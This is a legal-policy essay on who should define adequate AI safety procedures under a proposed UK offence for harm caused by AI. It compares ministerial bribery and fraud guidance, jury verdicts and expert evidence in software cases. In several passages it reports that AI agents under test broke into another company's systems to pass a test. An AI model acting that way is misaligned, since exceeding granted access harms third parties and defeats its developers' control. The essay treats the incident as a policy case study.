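# Who Should Set the Benchmark of Adequate AI Safety Procedures

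## The procedures defence and the question of who defines it

An organisation commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone acting for it does a specified wrong and the organisation cannot prove that it took proper steps to prevent that wrong. The United Kingdom introduced this type of offence for bribery in 2010 and later extended it to facilitating tax evasion and to fraud. A 2026 proposal would extend it again, to companies whose artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause serious harm.

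A company facing such a charge can avoid conviction through the procedures defence. It must prove on the balance of probabilities (that is, show it is more likely than not) that its preventive procedures were adequate or reasonable. Someone must decide what counts as adequate or reasonable for a company that trains and runs advanced AI models. A court can decide after the harm, or a minister, a regulator, a standards body or the AI companies themselves can write a text beforehand. The benchmark is the text or judgment against which the court measures a company's precautions, so whoever sets it decides in practice which companies are convicted.

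### How the offence works

Section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010* is the model. The prosecution must first prove that a person bribed somebody, whether or not that person has been convicted. It must then prove that the briber was "associated" with the company, which covers anyone who performs services for it in any capacity (such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary), and intended to win or keep business or a business advantage for it. The company is then guilty unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures designed to prevent" such conduct. For example, if a sales agent abroad bribes an official to win a contract, the prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew. The company has to use its training records, its checks on the agent and its audits to persuade the court that its procedures were adequate.

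Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies the same structure to fraud. It has been in force since 1 September 2025, according to Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025). It covers only large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The defence is worded differently, and requires the company to prove that it had "such prevention procedures as it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect", or that it was not reasonable to expect any. The court looks at the procedures in place at the time of the fraud, which would matter a good deal in a field where good practice changes within months.

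"Adequate" is an awkward word here, because a company only needs the defence once its procedures have failed. A House of Lords committee thought it very unlikely that courts would read the word so strictly as to defeat the defence. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, nonetheless preferred "reasonable in all the circumstances" for any new offence, as a clearer statement of the same idea, in its options paper for the government, *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022). That wording only clarifies how strict the standard is, and neither Act lists procedures that would meet it.

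The reversed burden of proof makes that gap more serious. GC100, a group of senior lawyers at large listed companies, told the Law Commission that such burdens run against principles of justice. The Law Commission thought this one defensible because the prosecution must first prove the underlying crime to the full criminal standard, the company knows its own procedures better than anyone, the conviction carries less blame than one for the crime itself, and nobody goes to prison. It also pointed to the offence for care providers whose workers mistreat patients, where the prosecution must prove that the provider grossly breached its duty. The Law Commission understood that no provider had ever been prosecuted for this offence, and cautiously suggested that the heavier burden on the prosecution might be part of the reason.

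### An offence for harm done by AI

These offences do not cover the actions of an AI system, because they require a crime committed by a person, and an AI system is not a legal person and has no guilty mind. The Law Commission's options included an offence of failing to prevent computer misuse, but that would also have required a human offender. There may have been no human offender when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

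Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and former policy advisor in Australia, offered a way round this. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, replaced the underlying crime with harm. The prosecution would prove two elements:

- conduct by an AI system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, with no need to show knowledge or intention on the system's part;
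- the defendant developed and deployed the system, where deployment includes use inside the company as well as public release.

The company would avoid conviction by proving that it "took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence" to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

The proposal drops the requirement that the wrongdoer meant to benefit the company. The Law Commission wanted that requirement in most new offences, but would have waived it for neglect in care homes, where staff rarely mistreat people for the employer's profit and the provider already owes its patients a duty of care. The first reason carries over to AI fairly well, since an agent that breaks into a server to pass a test is not trying to enrich its developer. The proposal's second element looks narrower than Slabe may have intended, because "developed and deployed"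 seems to leave out a firm that only builds a product on somebody else's model.

Two rival proposals would reduce or remove the need for a benchmark. Mihailis Diamantis, a legal scholar, would treat an AI system that a firm controls and benefits from as the firm's employee, so that its conduct counts as the firm's own. Slabe objects that the firm's precautions would not count under this rule. The rule also requires a court to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which prosecutors may struggle to prove, and to fit a machine's behaviour to the elements of a crime written for people. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, favours strict liability in civil law, under which a developer pays for the damage however careful it was. Slabe accepts much of this for compensation but resists it in criminal law. He argues that convicting a company that "stood ready to prove it had done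 everything right" would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express, and would deter useful work along with careless work.

That last argument is persuasive only if somebody can tell careful companies from careless ones, and if a company can find out in time which it is. Slabe assures responsible developers that they would have "little to worry about", but he names no body to define "reasonable" and leaves the question to a criminal court. His description of the test also shifts from "reasonable precautions" in the defence itself to "all reasonable care" a few paragraphs later. A company that took nine out of ten sensible precautions might meet the first standard but not the second.

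Basing the offence on harm also makes a benchmark harder to write. The Law Commission wondered how to draft useful guidance on fraud, given the many ways of committing it. It also rejected a general offence of failing to prevent crime because of the burden on companies. Harm above a threshold is a broader category than fraud, since it could cover both an intrusion into a hospital network and help with a biological weapon, which require very different precautions.

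### What Parliament did in 2026

No offence of the kind Slabe proposes is in force. He wrote at the end of August 2026 that no existing crime squarely fitted the July intrusions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill then before the US Congress, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits, but he wrote that it would not mark the conduct itself as wrongful.

The British Parliament came closer to creating a criminal offence for AI providers in spring 2026. On 18 March, Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, moved a group of amendments on unsafe chatbots to the Crime and Policing Bill. One amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the official record, would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces material promoting terrorism or threatening national security. It would also have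 been an offence to supply a chatbot without a risk assessment for such material, or to fail to "take steps to mitigate or manage" a known risk before release. The maximum sentence was five years in prison. The Lords approved the amendment by 203 votes to 148, as de Wolfe reported for the broadcaster LBC.

On 14 April, the House of Commons rejected the attempt to criminalise developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). On 16 April, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on it and dismissed the government's alternative, a progress report by the end of the year, as "process not action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). The bill became law on 29 April (UK Parliament, 2026, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*).

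Law firms have since given conflicting accounts of the result. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a new offence of supplying a chatbot that produces prohibited content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) describes no such general offence, only a ban on tools that make fake nude images and a power for ministers to bring illegal AI-generated content under the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on internet platforms. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still treated the amendments as pending in June, after the bill had passed. Given the Commons vote, Stephenson Harwood's account is more likely to be right. Whichever is right, the Lords' text was not a failure-to-prevent offence with a procedures defence. Under its first limb, a provider would be guilty because of what its chatbot produced,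 however much care it had taken, and the last limb required "steps" without specifying how many or which.

### Guidance and its legal force

The Law Commission addressed the problem of undefined procedures by including, in its principles for any new failure-to-prevent offence, a duty on government to publish guidance on the procedures organisations can adopt. The bribery and fraud statutes both impose this duty on a minister. The Law Commission also wanted government to be able to issue extra guidance for particular sectors and to approve guidance written by others. The 2017 law on facilitating tax evasion includes the approval power, which the Chancellor of the Exchequer used to approve guidance by UK Finance, the banking trade body.

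The fraud offence has no equivalent. The Home Office's official guidance on that offence, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), notes that an industry may write its own guidance, but that such guidance is advisory and gives way to the official text. An AI offence copied from section 199 would have the same omission. This would be a serious drawback, because many of the people able to write detailed guidance on AI safety work outside ministries, and their guidance would have no official standing in court.

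Who writes a benchmark matters less if courts may ignore it, so authorship and legal force have to be considered together. A benchmark can have any of five degrees of legal force.

| Force of the benchmark | If the company followed it | If the company departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mere advice | No legal effect | No legal effect |
| Relevant evidence | The court weighs this in the company's favour | The court may weigh this against the company |
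| Rebuttable presumption | The court treats the procedures as reasonable unless the prosecution shows otherwise | The company must prove by other means that its procedures were reasonable |
| Safe harbour | The defence succeeds, even if a jury would have thought the precautions poor | The company must prove by other means that its procedures were reasonable |
| Binding rule | The company has met the rule, but may still answer for the harm | The company commits a breach, even if no harm follows |

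A defendant gains most when meeting the benchmark creates a presumption that its procedures were adequate, instead of only counting as evidence. The company ordinarily has to prove the procedures defence, and evidence in its favour does not change that. A presumption moves the burden of proof back to the prosecution. The *Bribery Act 2010* already uses a presumption against the company on a different point, under which the court presumes that an employee performs services for the employer unless someone shows otherwise. Kidron's clause contained a binding rule, since supplying a chatbot without a risk assessment would have been a crime even if the chatbot never produced anything dangerous.

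The fraud guidance falls between the first two rows. The Home Office calls it "advisory" but says a court will take adherence to its principles into account. The guidance provides no safe harbour, because even strict compliance may not be enough for a company with unusual risks that it does not address. Departing from the guidance also does not prove that a company's procedures were unreasonable. This is sensible for guidance addressed to every large organisation in the country, but it offers little protection to a developer of frontier models, whose risks are nearly all unusual.

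### Five tests for a benchmark

Whether to define a duty in advance is an old question in the economics of law. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act ("keep below 50 kilometres an hour"), while a standard's is set afterwards, when a court decides whether the driver was careful. Rules cost more to make, but standards cost more to use, because everyone subject to them must pay to predict what the court will decide, and the court must then work it out. The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often people will need the answer.

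Some invented figures show how this works for AI. Suppose ten companies fall under the offence, and each would spend £200,000 a year less on lawyers and consultants if it had a written benchmark. Suppose also that a trial comes once in four years and would cost £1 million less with such a text, because the experts would not have to build the standard from nothing. That is £250,000 a year on average, and the total saving is

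10 × £200,000 + £250,000 = £2.25 million a year.

If the text costs £4 million to research, consult on and draft, it must stay current for about 21 months to pay for itself, so one that is out of date after a year loses money. With a hundred companies, the saving is £20.25 million a year and the same text pays for itself in under three months. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and changes quickly, whereas bribery guidance has a vast readership and covers a subject that changes slowly. These figures leave out the harm itself, and a single serious accident that a clear text would have prevented, or that a bad text encouraged, could outweigh them all.

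Two of the tests come from this argument. *Certainty for the defendant* is how well a company can predict, when it decides what to do, whether its precautions will pass. *Speed of revision* is how quickly the benchmark changes after known risks or good practice change. Case law does poorly on both tests where trials are rare, and Slabe expects offences like the one he proposes to produce few convictions.

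Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making companies pay for harm afterwards with making them obey safety rules beforehand. Liability works better where companies know more than the regulator about their risks and how to reduce them, and it usually costs less to run, since the legal system acts only when harm occurs. Regulation works better where a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might never face a claim. Frontier AI developers know their models best, which favours liability, but the worst harms could exceed any company's assets, and victims with commercial ties to a developer may prefer not to sue, which favours regulation. Shavell favoured using the two together. He argued that obeying a regulation should not automatically free a company from liability, because the regulator will have missed things, and this is a reason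 to be wary of safe harbours.

His comparison supplies the test of *expertise*, which is whether those who set the benchmark can tell a precaution that works from one that merely looks thorough. The companies being judged hold much of the knowledge this requires, so *resistance to capture* is a separate test. A rule-setter is captured when it comes to favour the interests of those it ought to bind, which can happen through money and lobbying or through dependence on the industry for information and staff.

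*Democratic legitimacy*, the remaining test, is whether people answerable to voters chose the benchmark or can overturn it, and how closely they examined it first. Economic efficiency does not settle this, and legitimacy often conflicts with speed. For example, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reported that the powers over chatbots the British government sought in 2026 would let ministers rewrite large parts of the Act, while Parliament could only vote yes or no. Kidron objected in the Lords to "one person in one department having absolute power" over rules that had taken years of debate. Critics in Yan's report also feared that technology companies would find it easier to lobby a minister than to argue their case before Parliament, in which case the loss of legitimacy would also lead to capture.

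## Ministerial guidance under the Bribery Act

Section 9 of the Bribery Act requires the Secretary of State for Justice to publish guidance on preventing bribery. The government accepted this duty while the bill was before Parliament. The Ministry of Justice explained in its 2018 memorandum on the *Bribery Act 2010* that the offence was a new idea in UK law and that businesses needed help working out what the defence required. Companies and their lawyers have now used the guidance for 15 years, which is long enough to judge how well a minister sets a benchmark.

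### From the draft to the final text

The Act became law on 8 April 2010, in the last days of a Labour government, and the coalition that took office in May had to write the guidance. Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2021) records a House of Lords debate in which Lord McNally, a justice minister in 2010, described the pressure on ministers. He said opponents of the Act saw the change of government as a chance to delay it, and argued that it would burden small firms, discourage ordinary corporate hospitality and cause British firms to lose contracts to French competitors.

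The Ministry of Justice consulted on draft guidance from 14 September to 8 November 2010. It allowed eight weeks instead of the usual 12 because it wanted to publish the final text early in the new year, before the Act came into force in April. *Consultation on guidance about commercial organisations preventing bribery* (2010) set out six general principles, which the ministry did not intend to be "prescriptive or standard setting". The ministry received 179 responses, 80% of them from business, and held seven public events around the country.

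The guidance took longer than planned. The government had agreed to give companies at least three months with the text before the offence applied to them, so in January 2011 it moved the start date from April to July. Kenneth Clarke, the Justice Secretary, published the final guidance on 30 March, just under a year after the Act became law, and the Act came into force on 1 July.

The final version, the Ministry of Justice's *The Bribery Act 2010 Guidance* (2011), also has six principles, but the ministry rearranged them. Proportionality replaced risk assessment as the first principle, and the risk assessments that the draft wanted carried out "regularly and comprehensively" now had only to be "periodic, informed and documented". The draft's separate principle on effective implementation, which was meant to take companies beyond compliance on paper, became a phrase in the first principle,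 and communication and training took its place in the list. Clarke added in his foreword that nobody wanted to stop firms taking clients to Wimbledon or the Grand Prix. On balance these changes made the text easier on business, although most of the substance survived.

### What the six principles require

| Principle | What the company should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate procedures | Match its precautions to its bribery risks, its size and the complexity of its business, and enforce them | How much precaution a given risk calls for |
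| Top-level commitment | Have its directors reject bribery openly and help to shape the procedures | How a court can tell real commitment from a signed statement |
| Risk assessment | Examine periodically, and in writing, where bribery could occur | How often to repeat the exercise, and what level of risk is too high |
| Due diligence | Check the people who act for it, more closely where the risk is greater | Which checks are enough, and when to turn an agent away |
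| Communication and training | Make sure that staff understand the rules and can report concerns safely | Who outside the company needs training, and how much |
| Monitoring and review | Find out whether the procedures work and improve them | What evidence would show that they work |

The commentary under each principle narrows some of these gaps. A very small business may be able to explain its policy in occasional conversations, while a large one will probably need extensive written material. A company that hires an IT contractor may need few checks, but one that appoints a middleman to deal with foreign officials needs many. The warning signs listed include a bonus culture that rewards excessive risk-taking. The ministry also expected a court to concentrate on the procedures aimed at the person who paid the bribe, so good training at head office would do little for a company that never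 checked its agent abroad.

The ministry wrote that the guidance "is not prescriptive and is not a one-size-fits-all document", and that whether a company's procedures were adequate "can only be resolved by the courts". A company that departs from the guidance is not presumed to have had inadequate procedures, but the ministry did not promise that a company that follows it would be presumed to have had adequate ones. Even a certificate under an independently verified anti-bribery standard may not prove that procedures are adequate. The most concrete material, a set of 11 case studies, is in an appendix that is not part of the statutory guidance.

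The guidance is formally little more than advice, but it has had more influence than that in practice. Mondaq's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance* reports that the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the largest bribery cases, drew heavily on the ministerial guidance for its own 2020 guidance.

### The Lords review and the government's refusal

A House of Lords committee reviewed the Act in 2018 and 2019. UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010 “an exemplary piece of legislation”, say Lords Committee* (2019) reports that the committee held 23 evidence sessions and concluded that the Act was an example to other countries. The committee's chairman, Lord Saville, said that no witness had made any major criticism.

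The committee was less satisfied with the guidance, which it found less helpful to small and medium-sized firms that needed to develop formal procedures, according to National Law Review's *House of Lords Bribery Act 2010 Committee Publishes Post-Legislative Scrutiny*. The government already had evidence of a problem from a survey of 500 such firms that exported or planned to, summarised in the ministry's memorandum on the *Bribery Act 2010*. Nearly three-quarters of the firms that had heard of the Act did not know that the guidance existed, although about nine in ten of those that had consulted it found it useful. Firms spent an average of about £3,740 on professional advice, while those with procedures in place had spent about £2,730 on them. Kaplow's argument about vague standards predicts this sort of cost.

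The committee asked the ministry to suggest procedures that would probably give a smaller firm a good defence. It also asked for a statement that "adequate" means nothing stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances", the wording Parliament used in 2017 for the tax-evasion offence.

The government rejected both in the Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019). It said that the guidance was deliberately general, that government was not "best placed" to give more examples, and that government should not suggest procedures likely to succeed as a defence. It advised companies to ask their lawyers and said small ones could ask a trade body. On the meaning of "adequate", it replied that the two laws dealt with different crimes, that any comparison would need careful thought, and that nobody had reported problems with the wording.

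The reply on "adequate" is weak. The ministry agreed with the committee that the two phrases differed only in wording, so it could easily have added a sentence confirming this. The absence of reported problems is also poor evidence when there have been so few trials. One small company, Skansen Interiors, had already failed to persuade a jury that its procedures were adequate.

Lawyers and politicians did find the word unclear. Baroness Bowles told the Lords in 2021 that Parliament had at first taken "adequate" to be the lower bar, and that others later read it as the higher one because the procedures had by then failed. The barrister Clare (2021) noted that the section seems, on one view, to call for an assessment after the fact. The law firm Ashfords criticised the refusal in *Anti-bribery Procedures* (2019), subtitled "Time for a Redraft". In the ministry's defence, guidance cannot bind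 a court on the meaning of a statute, so the extra sentence would have reassured companies without fully protecting them.

The refusal to suggest procedures matters more for AI. Parliament had made the minister responsible for the guidance, but the ministry said that others knew more about the details. If that is true of bribery, which governments have prosecuted for more than a century, it is probably more true of the precautions an AI developer should take.

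### How often the text has changed

In its 2019 response, the Ministry of Justice said it had no current plans to amend the guidance, apart from possible minor changes on Scottish law. According to Hansard, Lord German told the Lords that the OECD's bribery working group had recommended a review in 2017 and later found that the government had not acted on the recommendation.

The ministry has apparently not revised its guidance in the 15 years since 2011, although its principle on monitoring is that companies should keep their own procedures under review. HFW's *SFO refreshes compliance programme evaluation standards*, which compares the bribery guidance with the newer fraud guidance, quotes that principle in exactly the 2011 wording.

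The guidance has probably gone unrevised because its principles are too general to go out of date. Advice to check your agents before you hire them is as sound now as it was in 2011. Parliamentary procedure does not explain the lack of revisions, since section 9 lets the minister publish them without a vote. Guidance that named particular tests for AI models, and the scores they must reach, would need revision far more often, and there is no evidence in this record that a ministry would keep up.

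The first edition took almost a year to produce, which is a fairer measure of how fast a department can work when it has to. The guidance on fraud took slightly longer.

### Guidance on fraud and tax evasion

Chambers and Partners' *Anti-Corruption 2026* notes that Parliament repeated the duty to publish guidance in section 47 of the Criminal Finances Act 2017, for the facilitation of tax evasion, and in section 204 of the 2023 Act, for fraud. The wording also changed from "adequate" to "reasonable" procedures, as a table in Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Publishes Guidance on Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2024) shows, and DWF's *Failure to prevent offences* treats this as a deliberate move away from the test of adequacy. Three departments have now each produced guidance, and the ministry's answer to the Lords shows its reluctance to explain how its own guidance fits with another department's.

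The Home Office published the fraud guidance in November 2024, which gave companies about ten months to prepare before the offence came into force, compared with three for bribery. The guidance follows the same six themes, with some improvements. According to HFW, monitoring now includes learning from investigations and whistleblowing incidents and reviewing information from the company's own sector. The bribery guidance says only that a company might consider learning from other organisations. The newer wording would suit AI well, because a developer that ignored a published account of another developer's accident would struggle to call its own precautions reasonable.

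The approval power in the tax-evasion law is the most useful feature of these laws for a technical field, because a trade body supplies the detail and the minister takes responsibility for it. The British Bankers' Association published anti-bribery guidance in 2014, which Chambers and Partners list among their sources, but it did not have ministerial approval.

Approving industry guidance would be harder to do well for AI. UK Finance, whose tax guidance the Chancellor approved, represents hundreds of firms, so no single firm is likely to control the text. A trade body for frontier developers would represent only a handful, so the likely defendants would be writing the benchmark for their own trials. The minister's approval would be the only check on them, and it would achieve little unless the minister's staff could notice precautions missing from the draft.

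### Two principles rewritten for a frontier developer

A rewrite of two of the principles shows how far general wording would go in an AI case. The principle on risk assessment might become:

*The developer assesses how its models could cause serious harm, through misuse by other people or through the models' own conduct, during training, testing, internal use and public release. The assessment is periodic, informed and documented.*

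Much of the ministry's commentary also applies to an AI developer's risk assessment. Senior managers should oversee the assessment and give it enough staff. The developer should repeat it when the business changes, such as when it builds a new model or finds a new use for an old one. The warning about bonuses fits a company that rewards its engineers for releasing models quickly. A developer would clearly have difficulty at trial if it had no written assessment, or if its board had never looked at the one it had.

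The principle is much less helpful for telling a good assessment from a mediocre one. Suppose one developer has its own staff test a model for two days, while another pays outside specialists to attack a similar model for six weeks. Both can repeat the exercise for every model and file the results, so both can claim to have met the principle. It doesn't specify which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard testers should try to bring them out, or what result should stop a release. Bribery guidance can omit such details because companies can find them elsewhere. For instance, they can look up a published index of how corrupt a country is thought to be, but no such index exists for an untested model.

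The principle on due diligence needs more adjustment, because the "associated person" whose conduct creates the risk is now the AI system:

*Before it gives a model new tools, permissions or users, the developer checks how the model behaves, in proportion to the harm that the model could do with them, and continues to check afterwards.*

This is sensible but limited. A developer who followed it would examine a model that can run commands on live computer systems more closely than one that only answers questions, much as a company looks harder at an agent who will meet foreign officials. The developer would also not rely on a single test before release.

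The Ministry of Justice suggests that companies ask about an agent's background and experience and follow up references. The comparison with a human agent fails here because a new model has no past employers, and an older model's record is an uncertain guide because the new one may be able to do things the old one could not. Testing a model can also be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face during a test showed. A developer that closely followed the rewritten principle might still have treated the test as the precaution and taken too little care over the computers on which it ran.

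General principles would thus help a court convict a developer that had done almost nothing. But frontier developers already test their models and record the results, so a trial would more likely depend on whether the tests were demanding enough and the containment strong enough. The court would have to start from expert evidence on those questions, because the minister's guidance would not help answer them.

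### Flexibility, accountability and lobbying

The ministry's main argument for principles is that businesses differ too much for anything else to work. Its experience with bribery supports this, since one text has served both small exporters and multinationals, and Argentina has used it as a model for its own guidelines. Lord Gold, a member of the Lords committee, defended the general wording by arguing that people can mostly use common sense to judge what is allowed. Common sense is enough to distinguish a modest working lunch from a Rolls-Royce included in the sale of an aeroplane, but not to decide whether a model that refuses 97% of dangerous requests is safe to release. The ministry's argument is also weaker for frontier AI, because a handful of companies build broadly similar systems and a single detailed text could cover them all.

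Because the guidance is flexible, a company that follows all six principles still cannot know whether a jury will acquit it. The usual argument for this flexibility is that a more definite text would reward companies for ticking boxes. That argument, like Shavell's warning about what regulators miss, is a good reason not to offer a safe harbour, but it does not justify giving companies so little guidance. A minister could list a few precautions that every frontier developer must be able to show, such as a secure environment for testing agents, and leave the rest to general principles. Developers would then know the minimum, even though meeting it would not guarantee an acquittal.

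Guidance written by a minister has more democratic legitimacy than guidance written by a company or a private body. The ministry had to answer the Lords committee in writing, and did so within about two months. But the Lords did not debate the committee's report until February 2021, almost two years after its publication, and Lord Saville admitted that the committee had failed to persuade the government on many of its suggestions about the guidance. An elected government may reject the advice of an unelected chamber. The weakness is that Parliament had no vote on the guidance, so members who thought it inadequate could only ask ministers to reconsider it or try to amend the Act.

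Lobbying is the most serious worry, because about 143 of the 179 responses in 2010 came from business and the final text was milder than the draft. This does not prove that business captured the process, since companies had practical knowledge the ministry needed and anti-corruption groups such as Transparency International also sent substantial responses. Ministers also did not give way on facilitation payments, the small bribes that speed up routine official work, which US law exempts and the Bribery Act does not. The imbalance would probably be worse for AI, because developers hold most of the technical evidence and the ministry would struggle to check their claims.

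Another risk is that when an offence cannot start until its guidance is ready, anyone who wants to postpone the offence has a reason to prolong the argument over the guidance. Waiting for guidance delayed the bribery offence by only three months in 2011, but a dispute over technical tests for AI could last much longer, and the tests might be out of date by the time it ended. Parliament could reduce this risk by setting a start date for the offence and a deadline for each review of the guidance, neither of which is in section 9.

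## Juries and expert evidence in Skansen and the Post Office cases

The Ministry of Justice left the meaning of "adequate" to the courts, but only one contested trial appears to have tested it since 2011. In February 2018, a jury at Southwark Crown Court convicted Skansen Interiors, a small office-refurbishment firm in London, of failing to prevent bribery. *The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*, by Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, gives the fullest account of the case, but it is not neutral because their law firm defended the company.

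### The Skansen trial

Skansen had about 30 staff in one open-plan office. In 2013 it won two refurbishment contracts worth £6 million in total. Its managing director had agreed to pay a project manager at DTZ, the property company that invited the bids. The prosecution alleged that the project manager had leaked information to Skansen, recommended it to his colleagues, or both. Skansen paid £10,000 to a company that existed to receive the money, on invoices for drawings and consultancy that nobody had supplied. When accounts staff questioned the invoices, senior managers told them to record the payments as overseas subsistence.

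A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, distrusted the explanation he heard for these payments and began an internal investigation. He also introduced the firm's first anti-bribery policy. The managing director agreed to follow it, but a few days later tried to pay the project manager another £29,000. Skansen stopped the payment, dismissed the managing director and reported the matter to the police. He and the project manager pleaded guilty to bribery offences. The company, which had ceased trading in 2014, pleaded not guilty and argued that its procedures had been adequate.

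The table sets the main points of its defence against the prosecution's replies and the awkward facts of the case.

| What Skansen relied on | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| General policies on honesty, one of them on a laminated sheet on the office walls | The firm had no evidence that it trained staff on the policies or checked that anyone had read them |
| Several levels of approval for invoices | Senior managers involved in the bribery approved the invoices |
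| Clauses against bribery in the building contracts | The managing director knew about the rules and paid anyway |
| A small, local business whose staff knew that bribery was wrong | The firm had few records of its efforts and had made nobody responsible for preventing bribery |
| The firm stopped the largest payment | It did so after a new chief executive had started an investigation and written a specific policy |

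The jury rejected the defence. Skansen had no assets, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without a penalty. The Crown Prosecution Service had justified the cost of prosecuting such a company by saying that a conviction would "send a message" to the industry about adequate procedures.

The verdict was probably right. The firm's controls depended on senior managers being honest, and a junior clerk who suspected them had no formal way to report it without going through them. But the firm's argument about its size had some merit, because under the ministry's guidance a very small business could explain its policy in conversation. Other small firms would have benefited from knowing whether the jury rejected that argument or doubted that the conversations had taken place.

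### Why the verdict left no benchmark

English juries give no reasons, and jurors commit an offence if they reveal their deliberations. Jurors do not have to agree on why they convict. In Skansen's case, some might have objected to the lack of training and others to the missing policy or the invoices. The verdict establishes only that Skansen's controls together failed to persuade one jury that they were adequate. A company with the same controls plus annual training cannot tell from this whether it would be acquitted.

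Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) notes that no judicial guidance emerged from Skansen on what juries should consider, and Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* attributes this to the case being a jury trial. An appeal might have produced a ruling on the meaning of "adequate", but Skansen had no assets and received no sentence, so it had little reason to pay for an appeal.

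Lawyers therefore looked for lessons in the prosecutor's speeches. Qureshi and colleagues suggested that even small firms may need written procedures specific to bribery, and proof that staff have read them. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reported that a senior official at the Serious Fraud Office was already citing the case in March 2018 as evidence of the "high bar" for the defence. The advice is sensible for a company that wants to avoid prosecution, but it relies on the prosecution's arguments, and the jury may not have accepted all of them.

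One of those arguments would be harmful if prosecutors used it in AI cases. According to Clifford Chance, the prosecution treated the new anti-bribery policy as an admission that the earlier arrangements were deficient. On that reasoning, a developer that tightened its security after an accident would be giving the prosecution evidence. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar using later improvements to prove negligence or culpable conduct, so that people are not punished for making things safer. An AI offence would need a similar rule.

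No later jury appears to have ruled on the defence. Some companies have admitted the offence instead, including the oil-services company Petrofac, which pleaded guilty to seven counts in 2021. The most likely next test is the prosecution of United Insurance Brokers, a London firm accused of failing to prevent bribes to officials in Ecuador. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*, a contested trial would be the office's first before a jury for this offence. The timeline in the office's *United Insurance Brokers Limited* (2025) ends with an order for the company to attend the Crown Court in June 2025.

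The alleged bribes in that case date from 2013 to 2016, so at least nine years passed before the charge. Skansen's trial came about five years after its contracts. At that pace, a jury would judge a developer's 2026 precautions in 2031, when the model and probably the testing methods would be long out of date. The law would require the jury to apply the standards of 2026, but developers in 2031 would learn little from the verdict.

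### One accounting system in two courts

The Skansen jury did not need technical knowledge, since anyone can understand a false invoice. The prosecutions of Post Office branch managers are a better guide to how courts handle software. They depended on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu that the Post Office began using around 2000. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused its manager of theft or false accounting.

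Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. In October 2010 she stood trial at Guildford Crown Court for stealing about £74,000. Unlike most defendants in these cases, she had her own expert, the computer specialist Charles McLachlan. He described ways in which Horizon could have produced a false shortfall, but he did not have the internal error records that would have helped him check whether any had happened. Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, gave expert evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

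In the weeks before the trial, staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that caused false discrepancies at dozens of branches. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than Misra had used, so it did not explain her shortfall, but the jury should have known about it when weighing claims that the system was reliable. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had breached his duties as an expert by failing to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood those duties. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in April 2021, along with 38 others, in *Hamilton v Post Office*.

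By then, a civil court had examined the same system far more thoroughly. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, the Horizon Issues judgment, about 550 branch managers sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser, who had long experience of technology disputes, had to answer 15 questions about how Horizon worked. The trial ran from March to July 2019, with an interruption. Each side had an expert, Jason Coyne for the branch managers and Robert Worden for the Post Office. They wrote long reports, produced joint statements of what they agreed and disputed, and faced days of cross-examination.

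Coyne and Worden disagreed partly about method. Coyne worked through Fujitsu's records of known errors to find bugs that had affected branch accounts. Worden relied heavily on statistics, and argued that bugs were too rare, across millions of monthly branch accounts, to explain more than a tiny part of the claimed losses. Fraser rejected those calculations. An average over all branches is weak evidence about a particular branch with a fault, and the result depended on assumptions about undetected bugs. In December 2019, Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its successor also had serious faults, although the latest version was much better. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts from outside the branch.

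The two cases differed in more than whether a judge or a jury decided them, and access to evidence was probably the most important difference. Coyne had thousands of error records that McLachlan never saw, because Fraser ordered the Post Office to disclose them after it had resisted. With only McLachlan's evidence, Fraser might also have struggled to identify the faults, so the cases don't show that judges understand software and juries do not. A litigation funder also backed the claimants in *Bates*. They settled for £57.75 million just before the judgment came out, and legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it.

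Under an offence like the one Slabe proposes, the developer would hold the technical records, as the Post Office and Fujitsu did, but it would also have to prove its defence, so hiding them would be risky. It could still leave out embarrassing tests when presenting evidence to the jury, so the prosecution would need the power to demand the rest, and specialists able to notice what was missing.

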